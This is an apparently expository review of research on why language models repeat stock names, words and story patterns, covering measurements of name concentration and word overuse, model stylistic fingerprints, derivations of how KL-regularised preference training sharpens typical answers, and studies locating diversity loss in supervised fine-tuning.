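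Unlike the watch at 10:10, the lighthouse does not seem to have been common in the training data. The data for OLMo 3 is public, and Hamilton and Mimno found the 11 words only rarely in its web text. Less than 4% of the stories in its post-training data (3,053 of 78,958) contained at least one of them. A default can therefore become much more common in a model's output than it was in the data. Hamilton and Mimno speculate that training favours stories with these words because such stories are free of copyrighted characters and adult content, but they leave testing this to future work.

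### What replaces a banned name

The obvious way to stop models from overusing the names Elias and Elara is to forbid them. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde tested this and several other remedies in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (November 2026). They generated 44,782 stories in English, Spanish, French and German with 20 models and variants. Each story had to include five pictograms in a fixed order, which the model received either as a picture or as a list of words.

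They measured concentration by the probability that two randomly chosen characters have the same name. If a set of stories has N named characters and cᵢ of them have name i, this is

SR = Σ cᵢ(cᵢ − 1) / [N(N − 1)]

For example, if four out of ten characters are called Elara and the other six all have different names, the probability that two characters picked at random share a name is (4 × 3) / (10 × 9), or about 13%. This probability averaged 7.3% across the 19 models that regularly named their characters, the same as if each model had picked at random from about 14 names. On average, a model's most common name accounted for more than a fifth of its characters.

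These favourites don't follow the popularity of names in real life. Elara, Elias and Leo were among the five most common names in all four languages. French was the only language whose top five shared a name with the five most popular names in the civil registry. The shared name was Leo, given to 16.6% of the characters and 0.7% of newborns.

The next table splits the collision probability between names already common in a model's ordinary stories (at least 2% of its characters) and all other names. The last column shows how many characters in the English stories had given names that appear in US records.

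| Method | Collisions on the usual names | Collisions on other names | Real given names |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.0% | 0.3% | 52% |
| Ban on the model's 20 most common names | 0.2% | 1.4% | 20% |
| Second model as reviewer | 0.2% | 0.8% | 38% |
| Speculative naming | 0.0% | 0.4% | 44% |

When the prompt banned the 20 names a model used most, the model repeated other names instead. Gemma 3 switched from Tiber to Hemlock, Ministral 3 from Elias to Veyra, and Qwen 3.6 from Elara to Zog. Mozo Quesada and colleagues call this the balloon effect, because squeezing the distribution in one place makes it bulge in another. In their results, the total collision probability fell from 7.3% to 1.6%, so the ban removed more than three quarters of the repetition, although they conclude that a ban merely displaces it. The bigger drawback was that the names became less natural. In German, the share of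 real given names fell from 43% to 9%.

Banning specific names made the problem worse for Llama 3.3 70B. The model ordinarily named characters in only 12% of its stories, but when given a list of forbidden names, it named characters regularly, calling 78 of them Zorvath and 73 Zephyrine. A general instruction to avoid clichéd names, without a list, did not measurably help the models as a group.

Their own remedy, speculative naming, separates the names from the story:

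1. The model writes the story with placeholders for the characters' names.
2. It proposes five sets of names and states a probability for each set, a technique called verbalized sampling.
3. A program looks up how often each name has appeared in the model's ordinary stories and in the current run.
4. In the strictest version, the program rejects any set containing a name whose share has reached 2%, then picks the most probable set that remains. If it has rejected all five, it takes the one with the least overused names.
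5. It puts the chosen names into the story and updates its counts.

This reduced the collision probability by 95%, to 0.4%. The first two steps alone, without any tracking, reduced it by 89%. But tracking was needed to remove names that kept recurring. Without it, Qwen 3.5 named 9% to 12% of its characters Elara throughout a run of 209 stories.

The 95% figure depends partly on how names are counted. Mozo Quesada and colleagues treat Kaelen Voss and Kaelen Thorne as different names. About 40% of the names in the speculative stories had two parts, compared with 3% to 5% ordinarily. When only the first part counts, the collision probability is 1.0%, barely lower than the 1.1% for the reviewer model. The method also uses 3.3 times as many tokens as ordinary generation.

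Three readers, one of them the first author, compared pairs of stories without knowing which method had produced them. Eight of the comparisons with ordinary stories produced a winner, and in six of those the readers preferred the names from speculative naming. That is too few comparisons to rule out chance. There is also no evidence that changing the names made the plots more varied.

Models repeat phrases as well as names. In a follow-up measurement, Mozo Quesada and colleagues looked at the first four words of sentences. The most repetitive model opened 22% of its stories with the same four words. All 20 models used the most common Spanish phrase for introducing a turn in the middle of a story.

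### Stock words in published writing

Many authors now use language models to draft or edit, so the models' habits also appear in texts published under human names. The largest estimate comes from *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak, 2026). The paper analysed 1.19 million open-access papers from 2017 to 2025, using 379 words that had become unusually common in biomedical abstracts by 2024. The words include "delves" and more ordinary ones such as "potential" and "these".

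For each word, they fitted a straight line to its frequency from 2018 to 2022 and extended the line to predict how often people would have used it without language models. Let p be the predicted share of papers containing the word, q the observed share and β the share of papers written with a model's help. If r is the share of model-assisted papers that contain the word, then

q = (1 − β)p + βr, so β = (q − p) / (r − p)

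Nobody knows r, but it can't exceed 1, so β must be at least (q − p) / (1 − p). In December 2025, "these" appeared in 50% of abstracts (q), compared with a predicted 33% (p). That implies authors used a model for at least 0.17 / 0.67, or 25%, of the abstracts.

Searching for a single word underestimates the share of model-assisted abstracts because many of them don't contain it. Holzwarth and colleagues therefore counted papers with at least one word from a large set, which nearly all model-assisted papers would contain. Their estimate of the model-assisted share rose to 68% for abstracts and was 89% for full papers. In simulated data with a known share, the method was accurate to within two percentage points.

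The 89% can count papers in which a model only lightly edited a single section, so it is not the share of the biomedical literature that models wrote. In samples of 255 words, the estimate was 68% for discussion sections and 32% for methods sections. Estimates by country for 2025 as a whole ranged from 28% in the UK to 85% in South Korea.

The estimate's main weakness is the predicted frequency. People may have picked up these words from reading model-written text, which would inflate the estimate, or may avoid them for fear of sounding like a chatbot, which would lower it. Holzwarth and colleagues think both effects are small compared with direct editing, and note that more than 70% of researchers in a mid-2025 survey reported using language models for writing.

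Other collections show similar growth. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) tracked 20 words that language models favour in arXiv preprints. Between 2015 and 2025, their frequency rose by 128% in abstracts and 131% in the papers themselves, so the change isn't confined to abstracts, the part that authors are most likely to polish. *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026) found the same kind of shift in another language, though its estimates for 2026 range from a lower bound of 33% to 81%, the figure from one setting of Holzwarth and colleagues' method.

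Individual words become more and less popular over time. *Have LLM-associated terms increased in article full texts in all fields?* (2026) counted such words in more than 200,000 abstracts a year from the publisher MDPI.

| Word | 2021 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delve | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Crucial | 3.3% | 9.9% | 7.9% |
| Enhance | 3.1% | 8.9% | 11.6% |
| Robust | 1.7% | 3.0% | 5.1% |
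| Thus | 4.8% | 3.9% | 2.6% |

"Delve" and "crucial" peaked in 2024, while "enhance" and "robust" kept rising. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) summarizes earlier research showing that several well-known markers of AI writing dropped sharply in early 2024, once people had learned to associate them with AI. The decline of "delve" therefore doesn't show that authors use models less, and a list of telltale words soon goes out of date.

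Punctuation and sentence patterns have changed too. *Em-ergence of the em-dash* (2026) found that the number of em dashes in the discussion sections of medical preprints rose 3.3-fold after allowing for length. *The em-dash em-beds in Congress* (2026) reports that the frequency of em dashes in US Congress press releases more than doubled in 2025. The analysis failed one of the validation checks its plan required, so the paper treats this result as exploratory. Neither result can show whether a model wrote any particular text.

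*I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) examined contrastive phrases in papers on language technology. "Rather than" and phrases like "X, not Y" rose most steeply in 2026, while the notorious "not just X but Y" rose only modestly. When the recent OpenAI models GPT-5.6-sol and GPT-6-sol wrote papers for the study, they used "rather than" even more often than human authors did in 2026. GPT-4o used such contrasts no more often than human authors did in 2019. The habit is therefore specific to certain models, and later models may well have different habits.

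### Each model has its own favourites

Language models write differently enough that other models can tell their texts apart. In *Frontier models need only one text* (2026), three current models distinguished texts from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google almost perfectly. They also gave similar descriptions of each company's style, saying that GPT models hedge and often use aphorisms, Claude models use dry wit and end quietly, and Gemini models string adjectives together and invent named sources in news articles. These explanations may not reveal what the detectors relied on, but some of the clues are easy to verify. For example, Claude puts spaces around its dashes, and GPT drops the comma before "and" in a list.

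Smaller and older models have verbal habits too. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) found that ChatGPT tended to begin with "certainly", while Claude often referred to "the text". *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* (2026) compared five open models by the word pairs that each used far more than the others. These included "beautifully captures" and "resonates deeply" for GLM-4, and "just fancy" and "stop trying" for Gemma 4. Such differences can come from topic as well as style, since the most distinctive phrase for gpt-oss was "merkle root", a term from cryptography.

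Related models are harder to tell apart. *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026) trained a simple classifier on embeddings of texts that models wrote without a set topic. The classifier identified the model family 80.4% of the time but the individual model only 49.6%. *Every Model Leaves a Trace* (Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues, 2026) could still detect differences between lightly adapted versions of one base model. Accuracy fell when the researchers removed obvious cues or paraphrased the text, though a substantial part of the signal remained.

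A classifier can identify a model from a few consistent habits even if different models write nearly the same content. A story about a lighthouse keeper called Elias probably comes from Gemini, and one about a lighthouse keeper called Mara probably comes from GPT, but the change of name gives readers little variety.

### How much human writers converge

Researchers have to give models and people the same task to find out whether models are less varied. Nobody has published such a comparison for metaphors about time, and if researchers collect new answers from people, some may come from chatbots. For short stories, they can use older human-written stories.

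Thennal and Hatzel (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, took 44 prompts from r/WritingPrompts, where users post ideas for others to turn into stories. For each prompt they chose pairs of popular human stories of 200 to 300 words, posted within 15 minutes of each other so that neither writer was likely to have influenced the other. They then had ten models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, write two stories for each prompt.

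In a sample of 100 comparisons, human judges saw one story and two candidates, and chose the candidate whose plot was more similar to the first story's. When the first story was by a model and the candidates were by a person and a different model, the judges chose the model's story 91% of the time. Even when the first story was by a person, they chose a model's story over another person's 73% of the time, although there were only 11 such comparisons.

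Thennal and Hatzel made the full set of 53,240 comparisons with software that summarised each story's themes, events and outcome before comparing them. The software agreed with the human judges 82% of the time. In 80% to 90% of cases for most models, the model's second story was closer to its first than a competing story was. The figure for human stories was 30.8%.

These two percentages aren't a fair comparison, because each model is a single author while the human stories came from different people, and two stories by the same person might also have a lot in common. Comparing stories from different models avoids this problem. When the story to match came from a model, a human-written candidate was the best match only 9% to 17% of the time, so stories from different models resemble one another more than they resemble human ones.

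The figure of 30.8% also means that a person's story was usually closer to a model's than to another person's. Thennal and Hatzel suggest that large models write a generic story in the middle of the human range. Such a story has something in common with most human stories, which differ from one another in many ways. When a stricter automated judge compared only the four closed or very large models with people, another person's story was the closer match 6.8% of the time. Against small OLMo models, whose stories were less like human ones, it was the closer match half the time.

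The human stories date from 2014 to 2024, so chatbots could have written a few of the latest ones. That would probably make the human set look less varied than it was. The sample also favours popular stories by hobbyists on one forum, and professional writers might differ.

Models' answers were also more alike than people's on other tasks. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) summarises an experiment by Wenger and Kenett, who found this on standard creativity tests even after controlling for how the answers were structured. *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (2026) compared six models with people on writing maths problems and commenting on student essays. The models' maths problems had embedding similarities 41% to 112% higher than the human ones. Their essay comments had similarities 27% to 50% higher, which rose to between 48% and 59% after the researchers masked superficial differences,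 so the models' apparent variety was largely in those details.

The essay comments also show that people have defaults of their own, and that these are stronger in the models' comments. Commands appeared in 47% of the human comments and 73% of the models', and corrections in 25% and 56%. Questions and personal reactions to the essay were uncommon in the human comments and rarer still in the models'.

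## How preference training amplifies the typical answer

A rater comparing two good jokes about coffee for a preference dataset may find no clear winner. If raters then tend to pick the more familiar joke, training on their choices will favour whatever was already common. Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this tendency typicality bias and calculate its effect on a model. They relate it to findings from psychology, for example that people can come to prefer something through repeated exposure alone, and that they tend to judge easy-to-read text as truer and better.

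### From a small bias to a sharper distribution

Preference training often assumes the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that a rater prefers one answer to another depends on the difference d between their rewards and equals 1 / (1 + e^−d). A difference of 0 gives 50%, and a difference of 1 gives 73%. Zhang and colleagues split the reward for an answer y to a prompt x into two main parts:

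r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y | x)

Here r_true is the answer's real quality and π_ref(y | x) is the probability that the reference model (the base model) gives that answer. Because a base model learns only to predict text, the log-probability it assigns to an answer roughly measures how typical that answer is. The weight α is positive if raters prefer the more typical of two equally good answers.

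Training then looks for the model π that maximises the average reward minus the KL penalty:

E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

To find the best π, let p be the distribution proportional to π_ref exp(r / β). Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, gives a short proof that the objective equals a constant minus β KL(π ‖ p). A KL divergence is zero when two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, so the objective is highest when π equals p:

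π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y) / β)

With the biased reward, the exponential contains the term (α / β) log π_ref, which is the same as multiplying by π_ref raised to the power α / β. Combining the two powers of π_ref gives

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^γ exp(r_true(x, y) / β), where γ = 1 + α / β

The last factor is the same for equally good answers, so training raises their base probabilities to the power γ and rescales them. Suppose a base model tells one of three equally good jokes, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If γ = 3, the cubes are 0.125, 0.027 and 0.008, which add up to 0.160, so the first joke's probability rises from 50% to 0.125 / 0.160, or 78%.

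| γ | First joke | Second joke | Third joke |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no bias) | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| 3 | 78% | 17% | 5% |
| 6 | 95% | 4% | under 1% |

If α is 0.2, then γ is 3 at β = 0.1 and 6 at β = 0.04. The same bias therefore reduces variety more when the KL penalty is weaker.

With α = 0.2 and β = 0.1, the third joke still overtakes the first if its true reward is higher by more than about 0.27. A joke with that advantage would win 57% of comparisons judged on quality alone. The bias matters most for requests with many answers of similar quality, such as jokes, stories and metaphors.

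The derivation uses the base model both as the measure of typicality and as the reference model. In RLHF the reference is usually the model after supervised fine-tuning. The optimum is then the fine-tuned model's probability multiplied by the base model's probability to the power α / β. If fine-tuning has changed which joke is most common, the typicality bias shifts probability back towards the base model's most common joke and may even increase variety.

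### What the HelpSteer ratings show

Zhang and colleagues tested for the bias in HelpSteer, a dataset that rates each answer's correctness and overall helpfulness separately. They formed 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with the same correctness rating, then estimated how strongly the difference in base-model probability predicted which answer raters found more helpful. The estimate of α was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of 0.07. Moving from one standard deviation below the average difference in typicality to one above raised an answer's predicted chance of being rated more helpful by 17 or 19 percentage points, depending on the base model. When they used all 28,283 pairs and controlled for correctness, the estimates were 0.46 and 0.49.

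Typicality clearly predicts helpfulness ratings in these data, but raters may not have been rewarding typicality for its own sake. Two equally correct answers can still differ in clarity, completeness or relevance. A muddled sentence is both less helpful and less probable under a base model, so part of α may reflect real differences in quality.

A second test in the paper has the same problem. Five base models assigned a higher probability to the preferred answer in 51.6% to 61.7% of pairs, depending on the model and which of four preference datasets was used. This test did not match the answers for quality at all. In one of the datasets, UltraFeedback, GPT-4 rather than people made the judgments.

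Even if the whole effect is bias, the estimates of α do not measure how much training would sharpen a model's answers, because the derivation uses the log-probability of a whole answer and the HelpSteer estimate uses the average per token. For a 100-token answer, the total is 100 times the average, so an α of 0.57 per unit of the average corresponds to 0.0057 in the derivation. At β = 0.1, γ would then be about 1.06, whereas putting 0.57 directly into the formula gives 6.7. Reaching 6.7 would require a β of about 0.001. For a ten-token joke, γ would be about 1.6 at the same β of 0.1.

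γ also depends on the scale of the reward. If a developer doubles every reward, α doubles, and γ rises unless β also doubles. The HelpSteer result is therefore good evidence that preference data favour typical text, but not that this bias alone causes a severe collapse.

### Narrow targets without biased raters

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that the standard objective can call for a narrow range of answers even if the rewards contain no bias. Their paper, which appeared at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026, uses the same optimum as the derivation above and compares two answers under it:

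log [π*(y₁) / π*(y₂)] = log [π_ref(y₁) / π_ref(y₂)] + [r(y₁) − r(y₂)] / β

Suppose a reference model compares time to a river 80% of the time and to a thief 20% of the time. The table shows how often it would choose the river after ideal training.

| β | Equal rewards | River scores 0.1 higher | Thief scores 0.1 higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 80% | 87% | 71% |
| 0.1 | 80% | 92% | 60% |
| 0.05 | 80% | 97% | 35% |
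| 0.02 | 80% | 99.8% | 3% |

If the rewards are equal, the river stays at 80% no matter how weak the penalty is. This explains why a default can survive training, but not why it would grow. GX-Chen and colleagues call a solution diverse only if every high-reward answer is likely. By that standard, a reference model that gives one of two good answers 99% of the time has collapsed before training starts.

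Small differences in reward do more damage. At β = 0.02, a gap of 0.1 multiplies the odds in favor of the higher-scoring answer by e⁵, or about 148. At β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as commonly used, the same gap multiplies them by more than 10⁴³. A reward model rarely gives two different jokes exactly the same score, so even a scoring error can decide which joke survives. As the last column shows, the answer that survives may not be the one that was most common at first.

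*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) includes a proof that the KL penalty prevents mode collapse, in the sense that every answer the reference model could give keeps a probability above zero. This is compatible with the argument here, because that probability can be so low, for example 10⁻⁴³, that the answer will never appear in practice.

### Is reverse KL to blame?

The usual penalty, KL(π ‖ π_ref), is a reverse KL divergence, which averages over answers from the model in training. The forward version, KL(π_ref ‖ π), averages over answers from the reference model. A common explanation for the loss of variety is that the reverse version is "mode-seeking". *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) attributes the loss of varied solutions to this property, and *The Choice of Divergence* (2026) argues that researchers have overlooked alternative divergences.

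The idea comes from fitting a simple curve to complicated data. If the data have two peaks and the curve can have only one, minimising reverse KL tends to place the curve on one peak, while minimising forward KL spreads it across both. But a language model can represent many peaks. GX-Chen and colleagues point out that if a model can match its target exactly, both divergences are zero when it does. Whether the optimal distribution has one peak or several then depends on the target.

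Replacing the reverse penalty with a forward one changes the target. Its optimum is

π*(y) = β π_ref(y) / (Λ − r(y))

where Λ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Take two answers that are equally likely at first and have rewards of 1 and 0.9. At β = 0.02, the reverse penalty gives the better answer 99.3% of the probability and the forward penalty gives it 91%. At β = 0.001, the forward penalty also gives it more than 99%. With equal rewards, both penalties leave the original ratio unchanged. Forward KL can therefore soften the concentration, but switching to it does not guarantee variety.

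### When training overshoots its target

In one experiment, GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, to produce either 1 or 2. Either answer earned a reward of 1 if it was in the correct format, and anything else earned 0. Across a range of β values, all but one of the runs with the ordinary objective ended up producing only one of the two numbers. In most of these, it was 1, which the base model was already more likely to produce.

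According to the formula, equal rewards should have left the ratio of 1s to 2s unchanged. A very strong initial preference for 1 might explain the runs that ended on 1, but not those that ended on 2, so the path of training must also have contributed.

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, describe one way this can happen. When training maximises the average reward alone, the update to each answer is proportional to the answer's current probability. For two answers i and j,

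d/dt log (pᵢ / pⱼ) = pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ

where a is the answer's advantage, its reward minus the model's current average. Suppose a model tells good joke A 40% of the time, good joke B 20% and a bad joke 40%. Good jokes earn 1 and the bad one earns 0, so the average is 0.6 and both good jokes have an advantage of 0.4. The update for A is then 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, while the update for B is only 0.08. A pulls ahead even though B is just as good. By the time the bad joke has fallen to 1%, A is about eight times as likely as B, compared with twice as likely at the start.

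Collapse is not inevitable under KL regularisation, although Sinha and colleagues conclude that it is. Their equation describes reward maximisation alone. With a KL penalty, the optimum restores the original two-to-one ratio between A and B. The drift also slows as the bad joke disappears, because the advantage of the good jokes approaches zero. But in practice, a weak penalty may not restore the ratio before training ends. In a test on a grid with four equally rewarding regions, the widely used algorithm GRPO put most of its probability on one region, even with an added incentive to explore.

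Dymetman examines rewards that are 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, as in much training on mathematics. All correct answers earn the same reward, so reward alone does not determine how a model divides its probability among them. Adding a KL penalty determines the division and favours variety. As the penalty's weight, β, approaches zero, the ideal target becomes the base model with its wrong answers removed and the proportions of the correct ones unchanged.

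But a real model may be unable to represent that target. A small β then puts so much weight on correctness that the model may do best by repeating a few safe answers. Dymetman illustrates this with sequences of three symbols that count as correct if the first and last symbols match. The model chooses each symbol based only on the one before it, so it cannot compare the last symbol with the first. It can still produce a correct sequence by repeating one symbol three times. At β = 0.2, the three sequences that repeat one symbol had 97% of the probability, and at β = 0.1 a single one of them had 97%. The other six correct sequences had almost disappeared, although different settings of the same model would have come much closer to the target.

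The common account of reverse KL is therefore partly right. If a model cannot match its target, the best compromise depends on the direction of the divergence, and reverse KL penalises a model far more for giving wrong answers than for leaving out right ones. Dymetman presents the extension to full-sized language models as a qualitative prediction rather than a proof.

### Do raters like "delve" and "nuanced"?

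Researchers can test part of this theory by asking people whether they prefer text containing words that a model overuses. Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, began with 21 words that had become much more common in biomedical abstracts and that ChatGPT-3.5 overused. The words were far more common in the model's output than in scientific abstracts, Wikipedia or a collection of mostly news text. They were not especially common in any regional variety of English, which counts against the popular theory that "delve" came from the English of raters in countries such as Nigeria. These comparisons are indirect because the model's training data are secret.

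The researchers then had ChatGPT write pairs of abstracts, one with at least three of the words and one with none. They recruited 201 people in India and kept 607 ratings of these pairs. The raters showed no significant overall preference, but when "delve" appeared in the first sentence, they tended to choose the other abstract. The raters may already have associated the word with chatbots. Forcing particular words into an abstract could also have made it worse in other ways.

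The follow-up, *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (Juzek and Ward, 2025), did not force the words in. It first compared two versions of Llama 3.2 3B, the base model and the Instruct version, whose post-training included DPO. Each version wrote continuations for the first halves of about 9,900 biomedical abstracts.

| Word | Base model, uses per million words | Instruct model, uses per million words |
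|---|---|---|
| Nuanced | 0.6 | 51.4 |
| Underscore (verb) | 4.3 | 124.9 |
| Firstly | 2.4 | 119.2 |
| Reliance | 1.2 | 40.1 |

DPO is only one possible cause of these increases, because the Instruct model also had supervised fine-tuning and safety training. To test whether raters could be responsible, the researchers had the Instruct model write many versions of the same abstracts. They excluded versions containing notorious words such as "delve" and selected 30 pairs of similar length in which one version used many more of the other words the model overuses. They recruited 400 people, mostly in Africa, to resemble the workforce that AI companies often hire. After the researchers excluded careless participants, 52.4% of the remaining 4,039 ratings favoured the version with more of the overused words.

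Juzek and Ward report this as a highly significant preference, but that conclusion depends on treating the ratings as independent. They also fitted a statistical model that allows for differences between participants and abstracts, but they used it to test whether the preference differs from 0%, when the relevant comparison is an even split of 50%. The reported figures imply a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so 52.4% is only about 1.5 standard errors above 50%. A real preference is plausible, but the experiment does not establish one.

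If the preference is real, it could produce an obvious verbal habit even if it is too weak for any one rater to notice. Under the Bradley–Terry model, winning 52.4% of comparisons corresponds to a reward difference of about 0.096. In the ideal solution, this difference multiplies the odds of the preferred version by 2.6 at β = 0.1 and by about 120 at β = 0.02.

The word "nuanced" does not fit this explanation well. Its frequency rose more than that of any other word, but raters chose the wordier version only 46.6% of the time when it contained "nuanced", compared with 54.5% when it did not. Raters might have learned to dislike the word after Llama's training, as they might have with "delve". The word might also have spread for another reason, such as its use in the example answers for supervised fine-tuning.

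### How OpenAI's models came to mention goblins

A developer can inspect the rewards directly. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models began to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. The habit became more noticeable with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI found it was concentrated in "Nerdy", an optional ChatGPT personality. Nerdy produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, nearly 80 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

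Some of that difference came from Nerdy's instructions to use playful language. But OpenAI also compared reinforcement learning answers that contained the words "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same tasks that didn't. Although nobody had intended to reward goblins in particular, the reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality gave higher scores to the answers with those words in 76.2% of the datasets it examined.

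During training, the habit also spread to answers without the Nerdy instructions, where mentions rose by nearly the same proportion even though the reward applied only to answers with the instructions. OpenAI thinks the reuse of model-written answers in supervised fine-tuning reinforced the habit. It found many examples with goblins and gremlins in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did without that personality.

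This is stronger evidence than a comparison of finished models, because the company could see which answers its reward favoured. But the account does not give the size of the reward difference or describe an otherwise identical training run without the Nerdy reward, so other changes during training could have contributed to the spread. OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words from its training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, so OpenAI added an instruction against goblins to Codex, its coding tool.

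### Biased ratings and narrow objectives together

The goblins are hard to explain by typicality bias, since an ordinary answer to a technical question seldom mentions one. They fit the other part of the theory, in which a reward difference makes a rare answer common. Both effects appear in a single formula if the biased reward goes into the comparison of two answers:

log [π*(y₁) / π*(y₂)] = γ log [π_ref(y₁) / π_ref(y₂)] + [r_true(y₁) − r_true(y₂)] / β

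Without typicality bias, γ is 1 and this becomes GX-Chen and colleagues' formula. If the two answers are equally good, the last term disappears, leaving only the sharpening that Zhang and colleagues describe. The two explanations are therefore compatible, and a small β strengthens both effects.

According to the formula, typicality bias would make river metaphors even more common if a base model already favours them. It is a less obvious explanation for Hamilton and Mimno's lighthouses, because the word was rare in the training data they examined. Typicality bias could still have contributed if the base model often chose a lighthouse when the prompt asked for a story but gave no subject. Otherwise, a better explanation would be a reward that happened to favour lighthouses, or some other part of post-training.

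To separate the causes, researchers would need to train several copies of one model, some on the original preference data and others on a version in which the more typical of two equally good answers wins only half the time. Repeating this at several values of β, with several runs at each, would show how much variety the raters' bias removes and how much would disappear without it. The HelpSteer test cannot show this because it examines ratings rather than models trained on them.

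The answer would affect the choice of remedy. Unbiased ratings would stop training from favouring an answer merely because it is typical, but the model would still inherit an 80% preference for rivers from the reference model. Removing that preference requires a different target, such as that of MARA, a method from GX-Chen and colleagues that gives rarer good answers a higher reward.

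## Which stage of training removes the variety

Preference training can in theory narrow a model's answers a great deal, but developers usually fine-tune the model on example answers first, and much of the variety may already be gone by then. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) note in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* that earlier studies attributed the loss to different stages: the reward step in a 2024 study of creative tasks, and in later studies, DPO for stories and supervised fine-tuning for reasoning. None of these studies separated the effects of the training method from those of the data.

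### Three training lines from one base model

Karouzos and colleagues used OLMo 3, an open family of models whose developers release a copy from every stage of training. They compared 13 copies with 7 billion parameters each, all of which come from the same base model along three lines:

- **Think** reasons in writing before it answers. Its supervised fine-tuning used about 2.3 million reasoning traces and answers from two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. DPO and reinforcement learning followed.
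- **Instruct** answers directly. Its fine-tuning began from the already fine-tuned Think model and used about 2.2 million examples from more sources, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1. It then went through the same two later stages.
- **RL-Zero** skips the first two stages. Its six versions apply reinforcement learning straight to the base model, with different rewards.

The researchers drew 16 answers to each prompt in 15 tasks, which ranged from summarising news to writing stories. They deleted the reasoning and measured semantic diversity as one minus the mean pairwise similarity. The table gives the average change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

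| Line | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

On the open-ended requests that tend to bring out stock images and phrases, both the Think and Instruct lines lost variety mainly at supervised fine-tuning. In Instruct, fine-tuning removed 49% of the variety on story writing and DPO removed 9%. On questions about contested values, the figures were 65% and 11%. Karouzos and colleagues describe Think as collapsing at fine-tuning and Instruct at DPO, but DPO removed more of Instruct's variety than fine-tuning on only six of the 15 tasks, including news summaries and competition maths.

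All the samples used a temperature of 0.6, although the base model's recommended setting is 1.0. The lower temperature cut the base model's diversity by only 11%, so it can't explain a loss of 62%. But this comparison covers only the base model, and the trained models might lose less diversity at 1.0. Models much larger than 7 billion parameters might also behave differently.

*I've Seen How This Goes* (Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng, 2026) measured variety in the older OLMo 2, sampling at a temperature of 1.0. A separate language model read ten answers to the same prompt in a row, and the study measured how hard the last one still was to predict, which is easy if the answers are all alike. It multiplied this by a measure of plausibility so that gibberish would not count as variety. On 150 everyday instructions, the score fell from 0.481 for the base model to 0.329 after supervised fine-tuning,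 0.286 after DPO and 0.281 after reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning accounts for about three quarters of that drop, and for a little under two thirds of the drop on 39 prompts from a novelty benchmark.

### The chat template

Khoriaty and colleagues gave the base model the bare prompt but gave the later versions the same prompt in a chat template, which adds markers separating the user's turn from the assistant's. Some of the drop they measured at fine-tuning could therefore come from the template.

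Yun, An and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Price of Format* by running the same five models on nine tasks, with and without their templates. Answers were more varied without the template in 41 of the 45 comparisons. On a story-completion task, removing the template doubled the diversity of Llama 3 8B's answers, from 0.19 to 0.38. In another test, a model wrote 1,024 news items, which were overwhelmingly about science with the template but also covered sport, health and politics without it. Replacing the template's markers with meaningless ones, or with the plain words "user" and "assistant", recovered only part of the variety. The five models date from 2023 and 2024, but several sizes of the newer Qwen3 showed the same gap.

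Removing the template leaves a fine-tuned model's weights unchanged but gives it input in a format it wasn't fine-tuned on, so it may behave more like a base model, including in its weaknesses. One small model that Yun and colleagues had fine-tuned with a template scored 31% on an instruction-following test with the template and 16% without it.

A copy fine-tuned on the same examples without any template followed instructions as well as the first copy did with its template, and its answers to creative writing prompts were more varied (0.53 compared with 0.42). But on two short-story tasks it was barely more varied (0.40 compared with 0.36, and 0.39 compared with 0.38). The template therefore explains part of the loss of variety, but fine-tuning can make stories less varied without it.

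### More varied words, more similar stories

The OLMo 3 models' wording became more varied on ten of the 15 tasks in both lines, and less varied mainly on maths and code. Karouzos and colleagues measured this by counting the distinct words and short phrases in each set of answers and adjusting for length. On story writing, this score rose from 0.23 for the base model to about 0.80 at the end of both lines, while semantic diversity fell from 0.54 to 0.20 and the effective number of distinct stories among the 16 fell from 6.9 to 2.6.

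A check for repeated wording would miss much of the sameness, because the models write similar stories in different words. Base models often repeat themselves within a single text, which lowers their starting score and may exaggerate the rise in vocabulary. The score also doesn't rule out stock phrases, because one title or opening line can recur often among thousands of phrases that appear once.

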